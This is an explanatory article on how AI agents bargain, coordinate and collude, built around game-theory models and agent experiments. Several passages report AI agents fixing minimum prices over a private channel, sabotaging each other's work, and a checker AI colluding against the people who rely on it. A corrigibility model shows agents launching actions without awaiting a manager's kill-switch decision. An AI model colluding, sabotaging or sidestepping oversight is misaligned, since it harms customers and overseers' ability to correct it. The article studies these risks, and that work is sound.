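# Bargaining, collusion and coordination among autonomous AI agents, and the role of human mediators

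## AI agents acting for people, and three ways they can fail together

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, messages or trades. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. People and firms use agents to write software, deal with suppliers and set prices, and as more of them do so, their agents have to deal with each other more often. Two agents may haggle over a contract. The agents of rival sellers may stop undercutting each other, at buyers' expense. Agents working on the same files may wreck each other's work even though their owners have no quarrel. Economists and lawyers have long studied such dealings among people, often using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

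### Agents, principals and delegation

Unlike a chatbot that answers one question, an agent works in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. The system plans, acts on its surroundings, observes the outcome and starts again. An agent looking for a cheaper packaging supplier might search the web, send ten enquiries, compare the replies and go back to the lowest bidders with a counter-offer. In *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, Ko and Jin (2026) recall an older definition by the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings, who required autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability. Social ability, the capacity to deal with other agents, is the relevant property here, and Ko and Jin warn that agents may fail to coordinate even when each is competent.

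An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and delegation means handing the agent a task. People delegate to software for the same reasons they hire brokers and lawyers. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives three reasons, which are that the agent's time is cheaper, the agent is better at the job, or the principal would rather stay anonymous. The paper also describes how delegation can go wrong even with a faithful agent, because the principal cannot spell out every preference and the agent may misread the ones it receives. Selling a house is fairly safe to delegate, since the agent needs to know little more than how the seller trades price against speed. Buying one is riskier because the buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the street, the age of the roof and much else, and small errors about each can add up to the wrong house. An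 agent therefore also needs to judge when to stop and ask the principal.

An agent can also have more than one principal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, its operator and the end user, all of whom may have a claim on its behaviour. For example, a retailer's free shopping assistant answers to both the retailer and the shopper, whose interests differ on price.

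One principal can also run many agents. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task among subagents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, which delegates subtasks to subagents. The orchestrator writes its subagents' instructions and receives their output, and all of them work for the same principal, who gains or loses by the result.

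Very little of this holds when the other agent belongs to someone else. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a sale in which the seller's agent may have a limit on discounts, the buyer's agent may have a spending cap, and the two estimate the product's value to the buyer differently. A sale can then fall through even if both agents follow the same rule of fairness. Say the product costs the seller 60 and both agents aim to split the gain equally. The seller's agent estimates the buyer's value at 100, so it asks for 80. The buyer's agent estimates it at 76, so it considers 68 fair and walks away from 80. If the buyer's agent is right, any price between 60 and 76 would have left both principals better off.

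Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments with the company's Claude models, places the present difficulty at the same boundary. Agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with a defined input and output, but they struggle as lasting peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Firms can cross that boundary without noticing. Reid and colleagues observe that when a company builds a customer-service agent for human customers, it takes only one customer sending an agent instead for the company to have an agent of unknown origin in its system.

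Such dealings have begun, but unevenly. From 2017 many German petrol stations adopted software, simpler than today's agents, that adjusted prices to rivals' behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that margins rose where stations had competitors. In July 2026 the trade publication PYMNTS described agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals (*Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, 2026). Earlier that month it reported that journalists at The Wall Street Journal had talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish (*The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons*, 2026).

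The journalists were people, though, and deals with agents on both sides still happen mostly in experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that hardly any had deliberately connected agents across business functions, and that customer-facing agents mostly had narrow jobs and strict guardrails. Most of what we know about how unfamiliar agents interact therefore comes from laboratory experiments and theory.

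### One game in numbers

Suppose two petrol stations, North and South, are on the same road. Each has an agent that sets the day's price, high or low. A payoff measures how good an outcome is for a player. Here, it is each station's daily profit in hundreds of euros. North's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | South charges high | South charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **North charges high** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
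| **North charges low** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Both stations charging high is not an equilibrium, because either could cut its price and earn 14 instead of 10. If only one charges high, it earns 2 and could earn 6 by cutting its price, so that is not an equilibrium either. Both charging low is an equilibrium, because a station that raised its price alone would drop from 6 to 2. The stations therefore earn 6 each in the only equilibrium, although they would earn 10 each if both charged high. Moving from 6 each to 10 each is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, if only the two stations are counted. Game theorists call any game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

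However, the stations compete every day, so the game is repeated. Suppose each agent values a euro of profit tomorrow at a fraction *d* of a euro today, and each charges the high price until the other cuts, then charges the low price for ever. Staying high earns 10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² + ..., or 10/(1 − *d*). Cutting today earns 14 once and 6 on every later day, or 14 + 6*d*/(1 − *d*). Staying high earns at least as much whenever *d* is one half or more. At *d* = 0.9, staying high earns 100 and cutting earns 68, so a patient agent has no reason to cut.

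Repetition makes the high price possible but not certain. Charging low every day is still an equilibrium. If both agents know which day is the last, the threat of later low prices has no force on that day, so both cut their prices. The threat then has no force on the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so both charge low from the start. Agents can also fail to cooperate even when theory allows it. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

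### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of agents by whether cooperation is desirable in the setting and how closely the agents' goals align.

Miscoordination happens when agents with compatible goals choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

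Conflict is a struggle between agents with different goals that leaves all of them worse off than a settlement would. Anthropic produced it by telling three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, and the agents sabotaged one another. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any outcome off the Pareto frontier (one where some agent could do better without any other doing worse) when goals partly clash and cooperation would be desirable. Their definition includes overfishing a shared fishery, even if there is no struggle between the fishers.

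Agents collude when they cooperate even though others have good reason to want them to compete. In one of Anthropic's pricing experiments, sellers' agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

The same failure can be both miscoordination and conflict. For example, two agents may be arranging a meeting for one principal who prefers Tuesday and another who prefers Thursday, though both would take either day over no meeting. Each principal's preferred day scores 3, the other day 2 and no meeting 0. Tuesday for both and Thursday for both are each Nash equilibria, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. If each agent books its own principal's day, there is no meeting and both score 0. That looks like miscoordination because the goals overlap so heavily, and Hammond and colleagues include nearly identical goals in that category. Their example is two driverless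 cars on one road, where a crash would harm both far more than overtaking could benefit either. But the goals in the meeting case do differ, and the result lies off the Pareto frontier, so it is also conflict by their definition.

Whether the agents exchanged messages before the double booking, and what they said, is a better guide to the type of failure than the payoffs are. When agents have identical goals, a single announcement solves the problem because neither gains by lying or by ignoring the announcement. In this case, each agent does better if it is the one to announce. If the two never exchanged a message, one would probably have prevented the double booking, and it is useful to call the failure miscoordination. If each announced its own day and held out for it, more messages may not help, and the agents lack a way to settle who gives in.

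Collusion differs from the other two failures because the colluding agents do well. In the petrol game, reaching 10 each takes patience and a correct reading of the rival, the same skills that would save a fishery. It is a failure only when we count the drivers, whose losses aren't in the table. They lose at least the 8 that the stations gain between them, and more if the high price stops some of them from buying. The same payoffs could describe agents sharing a server, where "high" means restraint and "low" means flooding it with requests. Nobody outside benefits from the flood, so 6 each is now the failure and 10 each the solution. Because the payoffs are identical in both cases, somebody has to decide whose interests count in order to judge which outcome is the failure.

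Collusion can also harm outsiders who aren't customers, such as people who rely on one AI system to check another. Several AI safety methods use this kind of check, and they depend on the two systems not cooperating. If the checker lets the other system's mistakes through, it is colluding against the people who rely on it.

### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

The examples so far suggest that a firm can't test each agent by itself and then trust the collection. Each driving model correctly followed the rules of its own country. Each petrol agent served its station faithfully, and drivers paid higher prices as a result. Hammond and colleagues make the general point about conflict that even agents perfectly faithful to their principals will clash if the principals' interests do.

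Agents can fail together even when one organisation configures all of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write of such systems, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Copies of the same model pose a further problem because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one run of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work together gave their separate branches of a software project the same name, which would have been fine if only one of them had chosen it.

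Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) express the claim mathematically in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. They study corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let a human correct it or switch it off. In their model, two agents each control one advertising campaign, under a manager with a kill switch. An agent can launch its campaign without the manager's approval, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. It expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 on average and the other's to lose 0.48, but is very uncertain about both. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 and earns the weighted average of their profits. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses wrongly.

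When the other campaign is not an option, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so each waits. When both campaigns are possible, each agent does better to launch if the other does. If the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting. If the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. Waiting is worse in these cases because it gives the manager the chance to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Both launching is the only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. By their own estimates, the agents would do better if both waited (0.39 and 0.40), but the first could then get 0.41 by launching alone. This is much the same trap as the petrol stations face, except that here the outcome weakens human oversight.

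The example proves that deference can fail to carry over from one agent to two, but not how often this happens. The agents start with a narrow margin, 0.49 against 0.48, and they choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. If the joint value is the sum of the separate values, deference carries over for any number of agents. However, Agrawal and colleagues regard that as the fragile case and report that deference broke down under several other ways of combining the values. When advertising campaigns compete for the same budget or customers, their joint value will rarely be the sum of their separate values.

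Training agents to be more cooperative won't solve all three problems, because collusion is itself a form of cooperation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that reducing one of the three failures can worsen another. Agents that learn to defer to a group become easier to draw into collusion, while agents that learn to compete and resist exploitation may become more prone to conflict and harder to correct. Developers would need to test groups of agents for all three failures, but Anderson found few such tests in the safety documents that AI companies publish with their models.

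## Bargaining theory: dividing a gain, private information and commitment

Two agents in conflict would both do better with a settlement, but there are usually many possible settlements, and their principals prefer different ones. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how parties choose a settlement and why they sometimes fail to reach one. Economists worked out most of it decades ago with people and firms in mind. It also applies to software agents because its results depend on what the parties want, know and can commit to.

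### The Nash bargaining solution

A bargaining problem consists of a set of outcomes that two parties could agree on and a disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. The theory describes each outcome by a pair of utilities, numbers that measure how much each party values it. The surplus is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much each party should expect from such a situation. The paper assumes that both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. Instead of modelling offers and counter-offers, Nash looked for a rule that meets some reasonable conditions:

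- **Efficiency.** The parties never settle on an outcome if another one would make both better off.
- **Symmetry.** If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing outcomes that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change their choice.
- **Independence of scale.** Measuring one party's utility in different units does not change the outcome. (Nash treats this as a fact about utility, but textbooks usually list it with the other conditions.)

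Only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the product-maximising outcome gives each party a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery between it and the (1, 1) outcome, and some such lottery would have a product of gains above 1. All the outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no gains add up to more than 2. In that set, efficiency and symmetry require a gain of 1 each. Going back to the original set removes only outcomes that the parties had not chosen, so the answer stays the same.

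Suppose a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer values the item at 100, so the surplus is 60. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. The product of these gains, (*p* − 40)(100 − *p*), is largest at a price of 70, halfway between 40 and 100, where each side gains 30.

If the seller has an outside option worth 20, such as another customer who would pay 60, its gain over its disagreement point becomes *p* − 40 − 20. The product is then (*p* − 60)(100 − *p*), and the price rises to 80. The seller makes a profit of 40 and the buyer gains 20, so each is 20 better off than without the deal. In this kind of sale, every extra 1 in the seller's outside option raises the price by 0.5.

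Equal gains are specific to deals in money. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a pen, a knife, a ball and other items, and the best swap gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. The two scales are arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill gained more than Jack. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would turn the 5 into a 10 and leave the swap unchanged.

Nash's bargaining rule does not depend on efficiency, which looks like the most optimistic of his conditions because real negotiations often end badly. Roth (1977) proved in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* that the same rule follows if one drops efficiency and requires only that both parties gain from the deal.

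Of Nash's conditions, economists dispute the independence of irrelevant alternatives most. Suppose the buyer's agent has a spending cap of 85. Nash's price is still 70, because the cap removes only prices that the parties would not have chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead proposed giving each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. The cap lowers the seller's best possible gain from 60 to 45 and leaves the buyer's at 60, so their rule puts the price at about 65.7. Both rules are defensible, so two well-designed agents could disagree about which price is fair.

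### Alternating offers and patience

Nash's solution specifies an outcome but not how the parties reach it. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model adds a bargaining process, and Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, gives a compact proof of its main result. Two players divide a cake of size 1. One proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the other player makes the next proposal, and this can continue indefinitely. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the cake by *δ*, which measures patience just as *d* did for the petrol stations.

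Every split is a Nash equilibrium of this game. For instance, one player could always insist on nine tenths while the other always gave in. But some of these equilibria rely on threats that nobody would want to carry out. At *δ* = 0.9, getting nine tenths next round is worth only 0.81 now, so a player who rejects 0.85 today hurts itself. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each strategy to be a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. This game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

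The split is easy to find when the players are equally patient. Let *x* be the proposer's share. The other player can reject the offer, become the proposer and get *x* one round later, which is worth *δx* today. The proposer therefore offers *δx* and keeps the rest, so 1 − *x* = *δx*, and *x* = 1/(1 + *δ*).

If the seller in our sale makes the first offer, it gets two thirds of the surplus at *δ* = 0.5 and the price is 80. At *δ* = 0.9 the price is 71.6, and at 0.99 it is 70.2. As delay reduces the surplus less, the advantage of going first disappears and the price approaches Nash's 70.

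Differences in patience matter more than who goes first. If the proposer's discount factor is *δ*₁ and the other player's is *δ*₂, the proposer gets (1 − *δ*₂)/(1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂) of the gain. A proposer with a discount factor of 0.95 gets 69% against an opponent with 0.9. If the less patient player goes first, it gets 34%.

A software agent's patience has to come from its principal's situation, because a program doesn't get tired or hungry. A buyer whose factory will stop on Friday without a new part is impatient, whichever agent it uses. The risk that another customer will buy the product first also makes a buyer impatient. The cost of running the agent matters too, but the formula fits it only loosely because this cost is closer to a fixed fee per round than to a percentage.

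Agents can exchange offers in seconds, so *δ* is very close to 1 for each round and the first-mover advantage nearly disappears. The more patient principal still has an advantage. If one principal's discount rate is twice the other's, that principal gets about a third of the surplus, however fast the rounds are. A cap on the number of messages can matter even more. When both agents know which offer is the last, the one that makes it can demand nearly everything, because the other's only alternative is no deal.

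The model also limits when the price of 80 from the earlier example applies. Suppose the seller can collect its 20 only by walking out. It expects about 30 from staying, so walking out is an empty threat and the price stays near 70. The price rises to 80 if talks might collapse for reasons neither side controls and the seller would receive the 20 when they did. An agent that mentions a rival offer should therefore expect the other side to ask whether the agent would accept that offer.

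With some small changes, the model no longer predicts a single outcome. Ray shows that with three or more players and enough patience, many different splits become equilibria, including wasteful ones. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) found that even two players can have several equilibria if they also play another game while they negotiate. An example would be two petrol stations that negotiate over a shared car park while competing on price every day.

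### Why rational parties miss good deals

In both models the parties know each other's payoffs and agree at once. Real sellers rarely know what a buyer would pay, and buyers rarely know a seller's cost. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that this lack of information is enough to make some deals that would benefit both sides fail, whatever procedure the parties use.

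Their theorem covers one seller with one indivisible object and one buyer. Each knows its own value for the object and regards the other's as a random draw from some range. The two draws are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile. Both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average gains. Under these assumptions, no procedure can have all four of the following properties, which Babaioff, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, list in compact form:

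- neither party expects to lose by taking part (individual rationality);
- each party does best by reporting its value honestly, if the other does too (incentive compatibility);
- no outsider has to put in money (budget balance);
- the sale happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does (efficiency).

A result about honest reports also applies to ordinary haggling, in which people bluff, because of an argument called the revelation principle. For any haggling procedure and the strategies that the parties use in equilibrium, one can imagine a machine that asks each party for its true value and then carries out that party's strategy, bluffs included. If a party could gain by lying to the machine, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original haggling, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. A result about honest reports to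 a machine therefore covers every procedure, including two AI agents exchanging ten thousand messages.

The size of the loss is easiest to see when the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain per pair of traders would be 1/6, counting pairs with nothing to gain as zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that under the best feasible procedure, the sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A positive difference of *x* has density 1 − *x*, so the average gain is the integral of *x*(1 − *x*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6. The procedure loses 44% of worthwhile sales but only 16% of the possible gain, because the sales it loses are the ones with the smallest gains.

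A simple game reaches this maximum. The two sides name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already found an equilibrium of this game. On a scale of 0 to 100, the seller asks for two thirds of its cost plus 25, and the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus 8⅓. A seller with a cost of 40 therefore asks for 51.7. A buyer with a value of 100 bids 75, and they trade at 63.3. A buyer with a value of 60 bids only 48.3, so they don't trade, even though the sale would have produced a gain of 20.

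Neither side has made a mistake. The seller would have saved that sale by asking for only 40, but it would have got a lower price from every buyer willing to pay more. The buyer has the same reason to bid low.

A third party could fix this by subsidizing trade, but in the uniform case the subsidy would have to average at least 1/6 per pair, which is as much as the trade is worth. A broker who controls the channel and wants a profit makes things worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that such a broker arranges a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, so only a quarter of worthwhile sales take place.

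Efficient trade can be possible when these assumptions fail. If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest, any fixed price between the two always produces a sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Shared ownership can also help. If each party initially owns half of the object, neither knows whether it will end up buying or selling, so the temptations to overstate and to understate its value can cancel out. Two principals who share a server from the start may therefore allocate it more efficiently than an owner and a would-be tenant.

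### Commitments and commitment races

A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices that others can see. It can help a bargainer more than a good argument. If the seller in our sale could make itself unable to accept less than 95, and the buyer saw this, the buyer would have to choose between a gain of 5 and nothing. A threat is a commitment to harm the other side unless it gives in. People often bluff about commitments and threats because they can usually change their minds later.

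Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that the advantage of committing first could be dangerous for AI systems that choose purely by expected consequences. Such a system gives way to commitments that others have already made, and exploits anyone it expects to give way. Each system therefore wants to commit first, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash.

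In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches conflict between AI systems, published an agenda with an example in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they find out that their demands conflict. In our sale, 60% of the surplus is 36, so the seller's agent would refuse any price below 76 and the buyer's any price above 64. These limits are 12 apart, so the sale would fail and the whole surplus of 60 would be lost.

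This can happen even if neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that commit to punishing unfair demands, but one judges fairness by Nash's rule and the other by Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In the sale with the spending cap, they would fight over the difference between 70 and 65.7.

One objection is that any intelligent agent would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that thinking takes time and the race rewards agents for committing before they have thought enough. Another objection is that AIs, like people, would rarely carry out ruinous threats. The reply is that software can bind itself by changing its code, and that reputation may restrain powerful AIs less than it restrains people. This seems plausible for the very powerful systems Kokotajlo has in mind, but less so for a purchasing agent in 2026, whose principal wants to keep its suppliers and has to obey the law.

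Attempts to dismiss the problem have not gone well either. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent AI could avoid being coerced by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on a narrower claim, that the proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

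### Programs that read each other's code

Commitments can also help both sides if they are conditional, as in "I will cooperate if you are bound to cooperate too." In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea as program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restates it using a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program.

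The standard example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee described it in 1984 and Howard in 1988, before the term "program equilibrium" existed. Suppose the petrol stations North and South play their pricing game only once, and North submits such a program, called Match. Match charges the high price if South's code is identical to its own and the low price otherwise.

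| South's program | North earns | South earns |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 10 |
| Always charge low | 6 | 6 |
| Always charge high | 14 | 2 |
| Match, with one comment added | 6 | 6 |

If South submits anything other than an exact copy, North charges the low price and South earns at most 6. Neither station gains by departing from Match, so both charge high without needing repeated play or patience, in a game where the only ordinary equilibrium is for both to charge low.

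The bottom row shows the weakness. Adding a comment doesn't change what a program does, but it makes the code different, so both programs charge low. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes this point about an equivalent program. Two firms would also end up charging low if they wrote the same policy in different programming languages or installed an update on different days. The stations would have to agree on the exact text in advance, and if they can do that, they have already solved much of their coordination problem.

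Researchers have looked for programs that respond to what the other program does instead of how its code is written. One such program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit it. But when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each copy seems to need a proof of its own cooperation before it can cooperate.

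The circularity is harmless because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. The code of the two programs guarantees that they cooperate if there is a short enough proof that they do. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length implies that such a proof exists and that the programs find it, provided the maximum length is large enough.

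Other programs simulate the opponent and copy its behaviour. In a small fraction of cases they cooperate without simulating, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this approach is easy to implement and works even when the other program is hard to interpret. The approach is harder to use with three players, because each simulation can start two more.

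Duclaux and colleagues also study the more realistic case in which each program has only partial information about the other, such as which family of models it belongs to. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged in a model where programs that earn more become more common. Such transparency could help two agents close a sale, but it could also help two sellers fix a price. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned about collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, so they see the result as a reason to control how much such systems can learn about one another.

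### Safe Pareto improvements

In the prisoner's dilemma it is clear which outcome the players should commit to, but most bargaining has several efficient outcomes, and the players disagree about which is best. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a way to reduce the damage when bargaining fails, without settling that disagreement.

In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert or yield it, and whether to bring an army. Bringing an army is better whatever the other side does, so both representatives bring one. If both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

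The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as a war, even though an unarmed clash is harmless.

| Representatives' choices | Payoffs with armies | Scores under the new instructions | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
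| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing changes in any other case. This is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the representatives would have played.

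If we assume that both representatives follow the only equilibrium in which they behave alike, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, war breaks out one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries can see that they should adopt the instructions without knowing how likely war is.

The guarantee holds only if the representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and if they play two games the same way when the games differ only in labels and units. The instructions must also be conditional, because if one country disarmed unconditionally, the other could send its army and get 5 while the first got −5. Program equilibrium makes such conditions possible, since each country can make its instruction take effect only if the other has given a matching one.

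The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two versions for AI systems. The first is simulated conflict, in which the agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if talks fail they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Two companies' agents could similarly accept the result of a simulated lawsuit. The second is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that a designer gives an agent so that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten something harmless. Oesterheld proposed this in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

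Safe improvements are attractive because nobody has to agree on what is fair or give up bargaining power. The main difficulty is that an agent might demand more once it knows that conflict will do little harm, much as a driver with full insurance might take more risks. Its counterpart would then have good reason to refuse the arrangement. Different parties may also prefer different safe improvements, so they would face the original bargaining problem again.

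*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs programs that renegotiate, replacing a wasteful outcome with one that is better for everyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that this work gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. Among other things, agents must commit independently and be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. Real agents may not meet either requirement.

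### Should AI agents bargain better than people?

The argument that AI agents should lose less of the surplus than people do is appealing, but each of its steps is open to question. It is that people miss good deals because they can't prove they will keep their word, because they hide the worst terms they would accept, and because they get stuck on how to divide the gain. Agents might be able to overcome all three obstacles.

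The argument's first premise, that agents can make commitments others can check, is reasonable for narrow commitments such as never paying more than 80. A person can only promise this, but a short conventional program placed between an agent and the contract can block any payment above 80, and others can inspect its code. Checking a language-model agent itself is much harder. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights and from instructions that its principal may keep private, and nobody can currently prove from these what the agent will do. Even if someone could, the principal might run a different program after the inspection. A device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible, which could lead to commitment races.

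The argument also assumes that agents can share private information safely. For example, both could send their true limits to a neutral program that splits the surplus and then deletes the data. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers such a program, so it doesn't solve the problem they identified. Suppose the seller's principal tells its agent that the cost is 55 instead of 40. The program then sets the price at 77.5 instead of 70. Secure deletion and an honest agent can't prevent this, because the principal gave the agent a false cost to begin with.

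The theorem assumes that the parties can't prove their values, but software could sometimes help them do so. An agent could give supplier invoices or audited accounts to a program that reveals only the resulting price. This could work for the cost of a tonne of steel, but not for how much a family wants a particular house, since no document records that. For values of that kind, more intelligence on both sides doesn't remove the loss. When values are uniformly distributed, a simple game in which each side names a price and they split the difference can already achieve as much of the gain as theory allows.

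Finally, the agents have to settle on one efficient outcome among many. Faster computation can help them list these outcomes, but not choose one. If they can read each other's code, they have more outcomes to choose from, because more outcomes become equilibria. Copies of the same model may find it easier to choose, as they might all regard an equal split as the obvious answer. Agents might also find it easier if they accept a recommendation from a shared trusted source, an arrangement game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. But principals can tell their agents to hold out for more, and they have a reason to if they expect the other side to accept an equal split. Safe Pareto improvements reduce the harm from a failure to agree, but don't make agreement more likely.

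The argument is thus strongest for routine purchases with documented costs, a standard contract and a customary way to divide the gain, and weakest for one-off deals where values are private and both principals want their agents to be tough. Experiments can test whether current language models even reach the deals that theory allows.

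## How AI agents bargain in experiments

Researchers have run hundreds of thousands of negotiations between language-model agents. The results look contradictory unless one separates four measures of success: whether the agents reach a deal, the total surplus, the share of that surplus that goes to an agent's own principal, and fidelity. Fidelity is the degree to which an agent pursues what its principal wants and respects the limits the principal has set.

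In the sale from the theory above, the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's agent believes that its principal values the item at 100.

| Outcome | Total surplus | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 70 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Sale at 95 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Sale at 110 | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| Sale at 70, but the buyer really values the item at 30 | −10 | 30 | −40 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

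An experiment that only counts deals gives every row except the last the same score. At a price of 110, the surplus is unchanged, but the buyer's agent has paid more than the item is worth to its principal. If the buyer really values the item at 30, perhaps because they already own one, each agent can report a gain of 30 from a sale that leaves the two principals a combined 10 worse off. Most experiments can't detect this kind of mistake about what the buyer wants, because the researchers write the preferences into the agents' instructions and no agent has to find out what a real person wants.

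### Reaching a deal

Recent models rarely fail to reach a deal when one is available. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated online business for a year and bargained with suppliers that followed fixed patterns of behaviour. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the sessions it finished with honest suppliers. This excludes the 10.9% of sessions that a model opened and never returned to.

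Agents that often reach agreement do not necessarily reach good deals. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compares language models with other kinds of negotiating program in a market of carriers and shippers. One program on the carriers' side found a match every time but had an average margin of −60.9. Another also found a match every time and averaged 68.6. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, a very small language model, found a match only 38% of the time and averaged −18.1, a smaller loss than the first program's.

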